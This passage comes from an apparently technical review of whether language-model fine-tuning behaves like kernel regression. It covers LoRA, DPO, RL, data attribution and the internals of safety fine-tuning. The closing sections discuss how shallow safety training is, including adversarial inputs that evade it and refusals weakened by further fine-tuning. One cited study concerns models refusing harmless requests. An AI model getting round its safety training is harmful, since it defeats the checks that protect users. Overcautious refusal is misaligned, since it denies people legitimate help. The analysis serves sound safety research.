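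A network that is perfectly linear in its weights could also develop intruder dimensions, because LoRA confines the whole change to r directions, each of which must then be large. Intruder dimensions alone are therefore not evidence against the kernel view. The calculation above also suggests that lower-rank updates have more side effects on unrelated inputs. No one has tested whether this explains the damage to pretraining performance.

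In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained models on up to billions of tokens of programming and mathematics data. At the usual low ranks, LoRA did substantially worse than full fine-tuning in the target domain but kept more of the model's ability elsewhere. Full fine-tuning changed the weights by a matrix of much higher rank than a typical LoRA update. The forgetting result seems to contradict Shuttleworth and colleagues, but they compared models with similar accuracy on the target task, whereas here LoRA had also learned less.

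Together with the RoBERTa-base results, this suggests that LoRA is nearly equivalent to full fine-tuning on small, easy tasks, and less so as the training data contain more to learn. The theory is consistent with this, since both sufficient ranks increase with the number of examples.

### Bias-only tuning, adapters and prefix tuning

Malladi and colleagues mention several other methods that train a small number of weights, but they test only LoRA. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss argument does not apply to the other methods.

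Bias-only tuning trains only the constants that the network adds to each layer's output. The gradient for those constants is g, so a layer contributes ⟨g, g′⟩ to the kernel instead of ⟨g, g′⟩·⟨u, u′⟩. The kernel no longer compares the layer's inputs, so two texts count as similar whenever the network's output responds to the layer in the same way. These gradients are a selected part of the full tangent features, not a random projection of them, so the resulting kernel is not guaranteed to resemble the full one. However, the update contains no product of trainable factors, so any nonlinearity comes from the network itself.

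Adapters are small networks inserted between the pretrained layers. A typical adapter adds Bσ(Au) to a layer's output. If B starts at zero and A is random, the kernel contribution has the same form as LoRA's, with ⟨σ(Au), σ(Au′)⟩ in place of ⟨Au, Au′⟩. Because of the nonlinearity σ, this inner product does not approximate ⟨u, u′⟩, even at high rank. An adapter's kernel can still suit a task, but it would differ from the kernel of full fine-tuning.

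Prefix tuning keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains extra vectors that the attention layers attend to as if they came from text before the input. The tangent features are the derivatives of the output with respect to these vectors. Unlike a LoRA update that starts at zero, an arbitrary prefix changes the model's output before training, so the kernel and the starting output f₀ both depend on the initial prefix. A badly chosen prefix could reduce the pretrained model's accuracy, and the larger starting errors would make linear training less likely.

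It is unclear whether anyone has measured kernel behavior for these three methods on language models. The linearization and fixed-features tests used for full fine-tuning would work with little change, and they would take less compute because there are so few trainable weights.

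## Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning in larger generative models

The most direct tests of kernel behavior used RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million weights, on tasks with a few possible answers. Chatbot developers train models with billions of weights to write whole responses, first on example answers and then on preferences or rewards. Several researchers analyze this training with the eNTK, but they mostly recompute the kernel at every step, whereas kernel regression makes the much stronger assumption that the kernel stays fixed throughout training.

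### A new kernel at every step

Almost any smooth network is nearly linear over one small gradient step, but training is kernel regression only if the same kernel describes every step. In the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x with target 4, the first step at a learning rate of 0.01 raises the output from 1 to 1.0609, while the linear prediction is 1.06. Later steps are even closer to linear, but the kernel grows fourfold over training.

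Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, turned the step-by-step description into a theorem about the finished model. At each moment of gradient descent with tiny steps, the output on x changes at a rate given by the current kernel between x and each training example, multiplied by minus the output derivative on that example. Adding up these changes over the whole run gives

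f(x) = f₀(x) + a₁ K(x, x₁) + … + a_N K(x, x_N)

Here K is the path kernel, the tangent kernel summed along the path the weights took. The coefficient aᵢ is minus the average output derivative on example i, with more weight on moments when the tangent kernel between x and xᵢ was large.

This looks like the kernel regression formula, but the coefficients depend on x, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the proof. The two-input version of the network, f(x₁, x₂) = b·(a·x₁ + c·x₂), shows this dependence. All weights start at 1, the only training input is (1, 0) with target 4, and training stops when a and b reach 1.9.

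| Input | Change in output | Path kernel with the training input | Coefficient of the training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.61 | 2.04 | 1.28 |
| (0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.40 |

Kernel regression would use a single coefficient for both inputs. Here the coefficients differ because the kernel of (1, 0) with itself grows faster during training, so its average puts more weight on the later, smaller errors. A coefficient can also be undefined, because the formula divides by the path kernel, which can be zero if the tangent kernel changes sign during training.

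Domingos gives another version that makes every coefficient −1 by moving the output derivatives into the kernel, but that kernel then depends on the training labels and isn't symmetric.

Domingos's path kernel theorem holds for any differentiable model trained with small enough gradient steps, including networks whose tangent features change completely, so it can't be evidence that features stay fixed. The path kernel itself depends on what the network learned during training. His broader conclusion, that the theorem casts doubt on the idea that deep networks discover new representations, therefore doesn't follow.

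Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) stated the result more carefully in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, as the claim that the time derivative of the network is exactly a kernel machine. They also proved a version for steps of ordinary size, with an error on the order of the sum of the squared learning rates. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves this bound, but the kernel changes about as much as before. Smaller steps therefore make the step-by-step description more accurate without bringing the whole run closer to kernel regression.

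### Instruction tuning

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied the step-by-step kernel to generative models. They ask what one update on a prompt and response does to the model's probabilities for some other response. For a model that predicts a single token, their answer is

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x)

where x is the training input, x′ the input being observed and π the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary. G is the output derivative, here a vector with one entry per token: the predicted probabilities, minus 1 at the correct token. K is the eNTK at the current weights, a matrix with one row and one column per token. A turns changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities.

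Each token in a response depends on the tokens before it. During training, however, the model receives the true earlier tokens instead of its own guesses, so one can treat each position as a separate prediction. The change in the prediction at one position of the observed response is then the sum of contributions from every position of the training response. Because the kernel compares whole prompt-response pairs, it can be used to study how training on one answer affects a different answer to the same question.

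Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion on 5,000 examples from a dataset of human preferences or from UltraFeedback, a similar collection. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts, including the training response, paraphrases by ChatGPT, responses to other questions and shuffled words.

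During supervised training, the probability of the training response rose throughout. The probability of paraphrases, which the model never trained on, rose at first and then fell, while that of shuffled words fell from the start. The model also became steadily more likely to reply with the correct response to a different training question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations, because a model that has learned the answer to question B becomes more likely to give all or part of it in reply to question A.

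These patterns fit the formula but test it only loosely. Ren and Sutherland mostly judged by intuition which responses the kernel would treat as similar, then compared the direction of each curve with what they expected. They explain the fall of the paraphrases by saying that the output derivative shrinks as the model learns, which weakens the indirect upward pull until the downward pressure from other responses dominates. But the output derivative multiplies both effects, so the balance can tip only if something else changes too. This could be the mix of errors across tokens, the model's current probabilities or the kernel, but the curves don't show which.

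### Preference training and the squeezing effect

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred response and lower that of a rejected one, so the step-by-step formula has two kernel terms with opposite signs. Earlier researchers noticed that long DPO runs make both responses less likely, which raises the question of which other responses become more likely.

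Ren and Sutherland's answer is the "squeezing effect", in which a step that lowers the probability of one token raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gains the most.

| Token | Before | After | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1.0% | 0.2% | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| Other | 90.0% | 95.7% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
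| Other | 6.0% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Other | 3.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

On the left, the rejected token was already unlikely. Pushing it down lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but halves the probability of two tokens that the step didn't target. On the right, the rejected token was the most likely one, and the probability of every other token rises.

In off-policy DPO, the responses come from people or another model, so the rejected response is often one that the model being trained would rarely produce. The case on the left is therefore the common one.

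DPO scales each update by 1 − a, where a approaches 1 as the model separates the two responses better than it did before DPO, so the updates shrink. This reduction can be weak, though. With the DPO parameter β at 0.1, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to widen by 22 before the factor falls from its starting value of 0.5 to 0.1. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that take both images and text, likewise attributes the squeezing effect to rejected responses that are too easy, for which this scaling often doesn't reduce the updates enough.

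The measurements fit this account. During eight epochs of DPO, the average log-probability of the sequence formed by the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63. During supervised training, the average log-probability of the preferred response had risen only from −130 to −90. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may be why models repeat phrases after too much DPO.

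As a remedy, they also tried training the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. ChatGPT and Claude then compared its answers with those of a model prepared in the usual way. The table gives the share of comparisons the new method won.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
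| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

This is better evidence than the curves, because the theory suggested an intervention that looks counterproductive but worked. The method also doubles the number of responses in the supervised stage, which might help for other reasons. Either way, the squeezing effect follows from how a softmax turns scores into probabilities, so it doesn't require a fixed kernel. It appears even in plain logistic regression.

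### Does the relative influence stay stable?

Ren and Sutherland write that assuming an unchanged kernel "might be too strong" for fine-tuning language models. They assume instead that the relative influence of one training example on different responses stays fairly stable. Under this assumption, the kernel can grow tenfold as long as an update still affects the same responses most.

They checked it first on a small classifier trained on handwritten digits, where they could compute the kernel directly. The kernel's size kept changing a lot after the first 30 epochs, but the ranking of which digits influenced which was fairly stable. The stable ranking is evidence for their assumption, while the change in size is evidence against a fixed kernel in the same network.

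For language models the full kernel was too large to compute, so they tracked a lower bound on its size:

‖Δ log π‖² / (‖A‖² ‖G‖²) ≤ η² ‖K‖²

All three quantities on the left come from the model's probabilities. Ren and Sutherland report that the bound was relatively stable for different kinds of response during both supervised training and DPO. But the kernel could still grow or rotate while its lower bound stayed steady. Ren and Sutherland also found that training on ordinary text strongly affected shuffled word sequences, especially at the end of fine-tuning, which suggests that relative influence shifted somewhat.

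Later papers have relied on this check. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland as having validated the assumption that relative influence is stable, but a lower bound cannot support a claim that strong. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same formula to study models that refuse harmless requests, and applies it only to the first token of the response. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) points out that in reinforcement learning, looking at a single step misses how the model's behavior changes cumulatively over a run.

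### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and a reward determines how strongly each one counts. Because the model keeps changing, so do the responses it trains on, and training would not be kernel regression on a fixed dataset even if the kernel stayed perfectly fixed. The final scores would still be a weighted sum of kernel values over all the responses sampled during training, but the formula with K⁻¹ would not apply. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the step-by-step framework to an RL method called GRPO and notes that the effective learning rate in GRPO differs from token to token.

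Tomihari derived the one-step formula for RL and used the eNTK's split into a representation part and a gradient part to explain why RL makes models' outputs less varied. Because of the representation part, an update that raises a sampled token's score in one context also raises its score in every context with a similar hidden representation.

After supervised training, the final hidden representations were quite similar, with a mean cosine similarity over 500 prompts of 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B. The values varied more in Qwen, where the standard deviation was 0.324 and the minimum was 0.042, than in Pythia, where the standard deviation was 0.085. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.6, an update that changes a token's score in one context changes it by 60% as much in the other. But Tomihari measured similarity only at the end of the prompt, where a chat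 template usually puts the same marker before every response, so similarity in the middle of responses could be lower.

Tomihari argues that when the reward is positive, these updates strengthen tokens the model already preferred, since it sampled them from its own distribution. This holds for a single sample but not on average. Suppose the model says "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, and both earn a reward of 1. Sampling "yes" raises its score by 0.2, and sampling "no" lowers the score of "yes" by 0.8. The average change in the score of "yes" is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, or zero. Confidence can rise systematically only if likely answers tend to earn higher rewards, or through side effects of training on a finite number of samples. Similar representations can spread such an increase to other prompts but don't create it.

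Pythia-2.8B's responses clearly lost variety in Tomihari's experiments, which trained the model with GRPO for six epochs, using an existing reward model to score them. The entropy of the first generated token, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are, fell steadily. It was 1.52 after one epoch on high-reward data alone, compared with 2.44 after one epoch on low-reward data. The responses also became more alike in meaning and style.

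Tomihari also found that the output layer learned fastest relative to its total movement. For each group of weights, he divided the distance moved so far by the distance moved by the end of training. The output layer got close to its final position earliest, though it did not necessarily move furthest.

This suggested training the output layer alone for one epoch before training the whole model. The first stage barely raised the reward, but the next epoch raised it more than standard RL did. The explanation differs from the one for probing in classifiers, where the output weights became much larger. Here the average norm of the output weights rose only from 0.9892 to 0.9893, and the hidden representations changed about as much as in standard RL. The largest updates in the first stage went to tokens that mark document structure, such as the end-of-text token.

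These results don't require a fixed kernel, and Tomihari doesn't test for one. The learning rate of 0.0000001 is small enough that 10,000 Adam steps can move a weight by roughly 0.001 at most, while a typical output weight in this model is about 0.02. RL runs like this one might therefore be close to linear, depending on how quickly the gradients change as billions of weights move together. The formula describes plain gradient steps, but the experiments used Adam.

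### Predicting the effect of training examples

Data attribution methods offer an indirect test. They use gradients to predict how a model's behavior would change if certain training examples were removed. If fine-tuning were kernel regression, gradients from the pretrained model would be enough for this prediction, because removing an example would only delete its rows and columns from the kernel matrix.

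*Helpful or Harmful Data?* estimates Shapley values with a method called FreeShap. The Shapley value of a training example is the average gain in test accuracy from adding it to subsets of every size drawn from the other examples. Computing it normally means fine-tuning a model many times. FreeShap instead computes the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) once and replaces each fine-tuning run with kernel regression. This works only if the fixed kernel reproduces well enough how accuracy changes from subset to subset.

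The researchers compared FreeShap with Shapley values estimated by actually fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, on subsets of 500 examples. They computed the correlation over 50 examples per task and repeated the comparison three times. A rival method shortened fine-tuning to one epoch.

| Task | Correlation, FreeShap | Correlation, one-epoch training |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (reviews) | 0.70 | 0.44 |
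| MR (reviews) | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| RTE (entailment) | 0.78 | 0.28 |

FreeShap does better on all four tasks, but a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variance. Some of the remaining variance is noise in the fine-tuned reference values.

Oddly, the agreement is weakest on reviews, where Malladi and colleagues' kernels matched fine-tuning best. Perhaps reviews are so interchangeable that each one contributes little, which leaves mostly noise to predict. FreeShap's formula also drops the pretrained model's output f₀. That could distort the results for small subsets, because predictions there depend mostly on the pretrained model.

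The researchers also tried FreeShap on Llama 2, a model with billions of weights that they fine-tuned with LoRA. FreeShap found mislabeled examples earlier than the other methods, and removing its highest-ranked examples hurt accuracy faster. These experiments test only how well FreeShap ranks examples, and only for classification. The researchers leave text generation to future work.

Choosing instruction data requires even less of the kernel. *LESS* selected 5% of the training data by comparing gradients at several checkpoints, so it did not need a fixed kernel. Models trained on the selected data, including Llama-2-7B, scored 2 to 5 points higher than models trained on a random 5%, and often beat models trained on all the data. Data selected using one model also helped other models, so much of the benefit probably comes from the data rather than from one model's kernel.

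Influence functions estimate how the final model would change if one training example counted slightly less, using gradients taken at the end of training and the curvature of the loss. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights and checked the estimates against slower iterative methods.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the curvature, to uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and to the fact that weights can change without a change in behavior. None of these is specific evidence against the kernel view. For example, even in a perfectly linear model, a large weight change orthogonal to the tangent features leaves the output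 unchanged.

*MAGIC* (2025) predicts how dropping part of the training data changes a model's outputs, and it does so far more accurately than rival methods by differentiating the final output through the whole training run. Researchers score these methods by the correlation between predicted and true outputs. MAGIC scores near 1.0 when the dropped part is small, such as 1%, where its rivals often score below 0.4. Its accuracy declines when 20% of the data is dropped. MAGIC also relies on linearity, but in the weight given to each training example rather than in the model's parameters.

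The two-weight example with a second input dimension shows the difference between the two kinds of linearity. Training on two copies of (1, 0), one with target 3 and one with target 5, brings a, b and the output on (0, 1) to 2. The model is then retrained from the start with less importance given to the second copy.

| Change in the output on (0, 1) | Second copy counts 10% less | Second copy removed |
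|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.0132 | −0.268 |
| Derivative through training | −0.0125 | −0.125 |
| Kernel at the starting weights | −0.0263 | −0.500 |

Like MAGIC, the derivative through training is accurate for the small change and poor for the large one. Predictions from the kernel at the starting weights are off by a factor of about two in both cases, because the kernel quadrupled during training. An influence function computed at the final weights would match the derivative here. Attribution can therefore be near-perfect even when features change a great deal, so MAGIC's scores are not evidence for or against kernel behavior.

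### What a direct test would take

It is unclear whether anyone has directly tested for fixed features in a generative model with more than a billion weights. The lower bound that Ren and Sutherland tracked comes closest to such a test. Computing the full kernel is infeasible because, in a model with 2.8 billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the tangent features for a single token position have 140 trillion entries.

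A test could use much less storage. The log-probability of a whole response is a single number, so its gradient has only 2.8 billion entries and takes about 5.6 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The test could compute these gradients for 100 prompt-response pairs before and after instruction tuning and compare all the inner products. Random projections would reduce the storage further. Inner products do not change if all the gradients rotate together, so the test should also evaluate the Taylor expansion at the trained weights.

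Attribution could provide a further check by comparing the changes that the pretrained kernel predicts with the derivatives that MAGIC computes. If the two agreed for a model trained to write responses, that would be much stronger evidence for kernel behavior than any attribution result so far.

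## What the kernel view implies for safety fine-tuning

Developers use safety fine-tuning to make a language model refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic text. It usually comes after pretraining and instruction tuning, and typical methods are supervised training on example refusals, reinforcement learning from human preferences, and DPO. If this training behaves like kernel regression, one might conclude that it leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place. The argument runs:

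1. Safety fine-tuning shows kernel behavior.
2. The output therefore changes only through a new weighting of tangent features that stay as they were before safety fine-tuning began.
3. Training therefore builds no new features.
4. What the base model represents, including things developers wanted to remove, therefore survives.

The conclusion is probably close to true for several models researchers have examined, but the kernel view provides little of the support for it.

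### Small weight changes are not a test of linearity

It is unclear whether anyone has tested safety fine-tuning for kernel behavior. The direct tests used small classifiers, and the studies of larger generative models recomputed the kernel at every step because it may change during post-training.

The closest substitute is a measurement of how far the weights move. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT2-medium, which has about 350 million weights, less toxic. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every group of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the average "norm difference" was below 0.00001.

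The cosine alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that length. The other figure is conclusive only if it is the length of the difference between the old and new weights. If it is the difference between their lengths, the weights could still have rotated noticeably.

Even very small weight changes can have nonlinear effects, and this could happen in the mechanism that Lee, Bai and colleagues found. A feedforward block adds up fixed "value vectors", each multiplied by an activation σ(x·k), where x is the current hidden representation and k is a "key vector". Some value vectors promote toxic words. DPO left those vectors almost unchanged, but small changes across many layers added up to an offset that moved x out of the region where the toxic vectors switch on.

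Suppose σ is a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If x·k falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the true activation falls from 0.5 to 0, but a first-order expansion predicts −0.5, which would mean the block suppresses toxic words. If x·k instead rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the true activation rises to 0.5, but the expansion still predicts 0. GPT2 uses a smoother function, so its errors would be smaller. Evaluating the Taylor expansion at the weights after DPO would show how large they are, and this is practical for a model of GPT2's size.

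### Fixed features allow large changes in behavior

If safety fine-tuning passed such a test, the change in a score would be ⟨φ(x), w⟩, where w has one entry for every weight in the model. Being limited to reweighting existing features is not much of a restriction when w has billions of entries. Even the far fewer coefficients of kernel regression are usually enough to fit arbitrary targets on the training prompts.

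In an extreme case, fine-tuning only the output layer can make a perfect safety classifier wrong on every request. If a two-class classifier separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, this happens when the output weights and biases change sign and all earlier layers are frozen. The output is exactly linear in the weights that changed, and the hidden representation of every request stays the same.

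Fixed tangent features limit how a safety update generalizes, but they don't make the model's behavior hard to change. With plain gradient steps, the update has little effect on a harmful request that the kernel treats as unrelated to the training requests.

### Tangent features and hidden representations

"No new features" could mean that the tangent features stay fixed or that the hidden representations do. In the infinitely wide networks of kernel theory, fixed tangent features imply fixed hidden representations, as long as one measures change relative to size. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the usual conclusion, that the hidden representations stay close to their starting values.

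*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) analyzes a three-layer linear network of width n, in which the length of a hidden representation grows like √n. One training step moves the representation by an amount of order n^r, where r ranges from 0 to ½ depending on how the starting weights and learning rates are scaled. At r = 0, the lazy end, the movement doesn't grow with width, so it shrinks like 1/√n relative to the representation's length, and the second-order term of the Taylor expansion shrinks like 1/n. At r = ½, the movement grows in proportion to the length, and the network learns features. For n = 768, 1/√n is about 3.6%, though the theory leaves out constant factors and assumes random starting weights.

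In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) dispute the conclusion that lazy networks have static features. They argue that a layer as a whole may change substantially even though each unit barely changes, and they trained ReLU networks on a word-prediction task to show this.

| Change in the last hidden layer | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change, whole layer | 4.90 | 10.56 |
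| Largest change in any unit | 0.096 | 0.138 |

The whole layer clearly moves. But lazy theory predicts that as width grows, the first row stays constant and the second shrinks. Both grew, so these networks may not have been in the lazy regime. St-Arnaud and colleagues also don't report the initial lengths of the hidden representations. If the units had a typical size of 1, the lengths would be about 100 and 173, and the layer would have moved by only 5% and 6%.

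St-Arnaud and colleagues also offer a proof that the inner product of two inputs' hidden representations keeps changing during training, however wide the layer. This is compatible with the standard account. By Karkada's scaling, the inner product grows in proportion to the width n, while its change during training stays of order 1. The kernel contains the inner product divided by n, so the change in that term still vanishes as n grows. This is hard to see in the proof, where the starting value is an average over units and the change is a sum over them. St-Arnaud and colleagues say that their setting keeps the last hidden layer finite while the other layers become infinitely wide. It is unclear whether anyone has answered their argument directly.

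For real models, a different gap matters more, because the last hidden representation is part of the tangent features but can be a tiny part. In Tomihari and Sato's measurements on RoBERTa-base after linear probing, the representation part of the kernel had size 51 and the gradient part 7,250. If these are treated as squared lengths, and training replaced an input's hidden representation with a perpendicular one of the same length while its other tangent features stayed fixed, the whole tangent vector would move by only about 12% of its length. A test that averages over the kernel would classify these features as fixed, although the last layer would represent the input in a completely different way.

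Fixed tangent features imply that fine-tuning creates no new features in a limit that pretrained models don't reach, and the usual kernel measurements can't confirm that this implication holds for finite models. Finding out whether safety fine-tuning changes hidden representations therefore requires examining those representations directly.

### Known features in the kernel's eigenvectors

The argument also assumes that the pretrained kernel captures what the model represents. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tested whether the kernel's leading eigenvectors correspond to features that researchers can identify independently. An eigenvector assigns one number to each input, so one can compare it with a feature's strength on the same inputs.

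The clearest example is a small network trained to add two numbers modulo 29. Researchers know that such a network uses sine and cosine waves of the two inputs and of their sum. The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply twice, each time after a block of 56 eigenvectors. The first block matched the waves of the two inputs, and the second matched those of their sum and difference. Perfect overlap with one family of waves would score 28. The first block scored 27.5 for the first input and the second scored 26.5 for the sum, while random vectors scored about 1.8. A one-layer transformer trained on the same kind of task gave similarly close matches.

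Lin then used Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model, to look for grammatical features such as nouns and past-tense verbs in 1,024 short passages. The score is the probability that the method ranks a passage with the feature above one without it.

| Feature of the next word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best principal component of the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
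| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eigenvectors did better on 13 of the 14 features, with third person the only exception. For both methods, the best of 25 directions at each of 18 layers was chosen on one half of the passages and scored on the other. The passages are simple children's stories, and a correlation doesn't show that the model uses these directions.

Lin's results make it reasonable to treat the eNTK as a partial list of what a model has learned. They don't show that fine-tuning leaves that list unchanged, and Lin stresses that none of these networks was in the lazy regime. In the addition network, the eNTK's overlap with the sum waves started low and rose fastest around the time the network began to generalize. Comparing the leading eigenvectors before and after safety fine-tuning would therefore be a good test of whether the fine-tuning builds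 features.

### Evidence that earlier abilities survive

The best evidence that pretrained abilities survive fine-tuning comes from a study that examined the internals of fine-tuned networks without assuming anything about kernels. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used small transformers whose abilities were known in advance. Some were compiled directly from hand-written programs, and others were trained on strings from an artificial grammar. A typical network could count how often one symbol appeared in a string, and fine-tuning taught it to count a different symbol.

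In some of the fine-tuning data, the old and new counts always differed by the same number, so the network could reuse its old count and add a constant. When Jain, Kirk and colleagues set up such shortcuts, they could often locate the adjustment, which they called a "wrapper", in particular neurons or layers in the later half of the network. Pruning a few weights or neurons could bring the old ability back, and a linear probe could still read the pretrained answer from the activations. Retraining on the old task restored the ability within a few gradient steps. The researchers found similar effects in language models trained on children's stories. Further fine-tuning can also weaken a safety-trained model's refusals, sometimes unintentionally.

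A kernel account is consistent with wrappers but doesn't predict that they are confined to a few neurons. Gradient descent on the linearized model changes every weight in proportion to its gradient, so the change is concentrated in a few neurons only if the gradients are. Fast recovery is harder to explain. With a fixed kernel and squared loss, the error shrinks at the same rates whether training makes a change or reverses it, so undoing a change on the same inputs takes about as many steps as making it. Recovery could still look fast if fine-tuning had left the new answers only slightly ahead of the old ones. These networks were trained with learning rates well below those of pretraining, which favors small changes under any theory.

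Lee, Bai and colleagues found much the same in GPT2-medium, where the value vectors that promote toxic words were still in place after DPO. They also lowered toxicity without training the model. They trained a linear probe to recognize toxic comments from the model's last hidden layer, then subtracted the probe's direction from that layer while the model wrote. Adding or subtracting a fixed vector in this way is called steering.

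| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT2-medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtracting the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Lee, Bai and colleagues subtracted a single vector from the model's last layer, choosing the strength so that perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, roughly matched DPO's. This achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Apart from the model's final normalization step, subtracting the vector lowers the score of each toxic word by the same amount in every context. Adjusting one constant per word would have the same effect, and that change is exactly linear and builds no features. DPO worked differently inside the network, but the comparison shows how little a model needs to change to score much better on toxicity.

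### Where the safety changes act

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied refusal more directly. In their artificial language, each input combines a task with an object, so that "design" is safe with "cycle" but unsafe with "bomb". They trained a small transformer to follow these instructions, then used supervised training, DPO or unlearning to make it output a special null symbol for unsafe inputs. They repeated some of the measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, comparing the pretrained models with their chat versions.

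In one study of safety fine-tuning, the weight change ΔW in the feedforward layers near the end of the network consisted mainly of a few directions. ΔW strongly affected unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. Adversarial inputs that got past the safety training had activations close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW barely affected them either.

Of the findings on safety fine-tuning, a kernel account best predicts that the total weight change, ΔW, mainly affects unsafe inputs and has few directions. A gradient step changes a layer's weights by −ηχ g uᵀ, where η is the learning rate, χ the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, g the derivative of the model's output with respect to the layer's output, and u the layer's input. An instruction-tuned model already answers safe requests as the trainers want, so χ is near zero on those requests and the unsafe examples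 supply nearly all of ΔW. ΔW therefore affects a new input only to the extent that its activations resemble those of the unsafe training examples. If every unsafe example calls for the same null symbol, the vectors g are also likely to be similar, which gives ΔW few directions. However, any short run of gradient steps would have these effects, so they don't distinguish kernel training from the alternatives.

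Jain, Lubana and colleagues also tested models with only part of the fine-tuning weight change ΔW added, and models with more than all of it. Adding more than the full ΔW made the supervised model more robust while its performance on safe inputs held up. Linearity would produce this, but so would many nonlinear changes. Suppose fine-tuning moves both weights of the network f(x) = a·b·x from 1 to 2. At x = 1, the output rises from 1 to 4. Extending the weight change by half gives an output of 6.25, while a linear model would give 5.5. If the output measured refusal strength, refusals would get stronger in both cases. Plotting the model's raw scores against the fraction of ΔW added would show how close to linear the change is.

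Other results from the same experiments fit the kernel view badly. The outputs of ΔW pointed mostly in directions that the existing weight matrix could not produce, so unsafe inputs acquired a new component in their activations. In the artificial setting, one direction came to account for about 62% of the variation among unsafe activations, compared with 12% for safe ones. Fine-tuning could not reshape hidden representations this much in the strict kernel limit, where they change by only a vanishing fraction. At least in a small transformer, a "minimal" change in the weights came with a large change in how the model represented unsafe inputs.

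Jain, Lubana and colleagues compare their results with a finding by Arditi and colleagues, also from 2024, that a single direction in a model's activations mediates refusal. If the base model already has this direction, safety fine-tuning mainly has to connect harmful requests to it. But if fine-tuning creates the direction, the claim that no new features appear is false, even though everything else the base model learned may survive.

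The two comparisons also use different base models. The artificial setting measures weight change from an instruction-tuned model, while the Llama comparison measures it from the pretrained model and so includes instruction tuning. Even a perfectly lazy safety stage would preserve only what remained after the previous training stage.

### The first tokens of a response

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared base and aligned versions of Gemma and Llama-2 and found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response.

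If the training responses are refusals, fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse right after the prompt but gives it no examples of stopping halfway through a harmful answer. Under the kernel view, how well the training generalizes from the first context to the second depends on the kernel between them. The kernel view therefore allows for a model that refuses at the start but doesn't stop once a harmful answer is underway, though it gives no particular reason to expect one. A network that learns features would have the same gap in its training data.

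How far into a response safety training has an effect also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a staged version and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Across three models, staged training produced about three times as much total suppression. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with ordinary DPO.

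Whether this counts against the kernel view depends on what differs between the two methods. With squared loss and a fixed kernel, training to convergence produces the same function regardless of the order of the examples. So if staging only reorders the data, kernel regression would not produce a threefold difference. But DPO's loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so training has no fixed end point, and the order of the examples can affect a linear model when training stops early.

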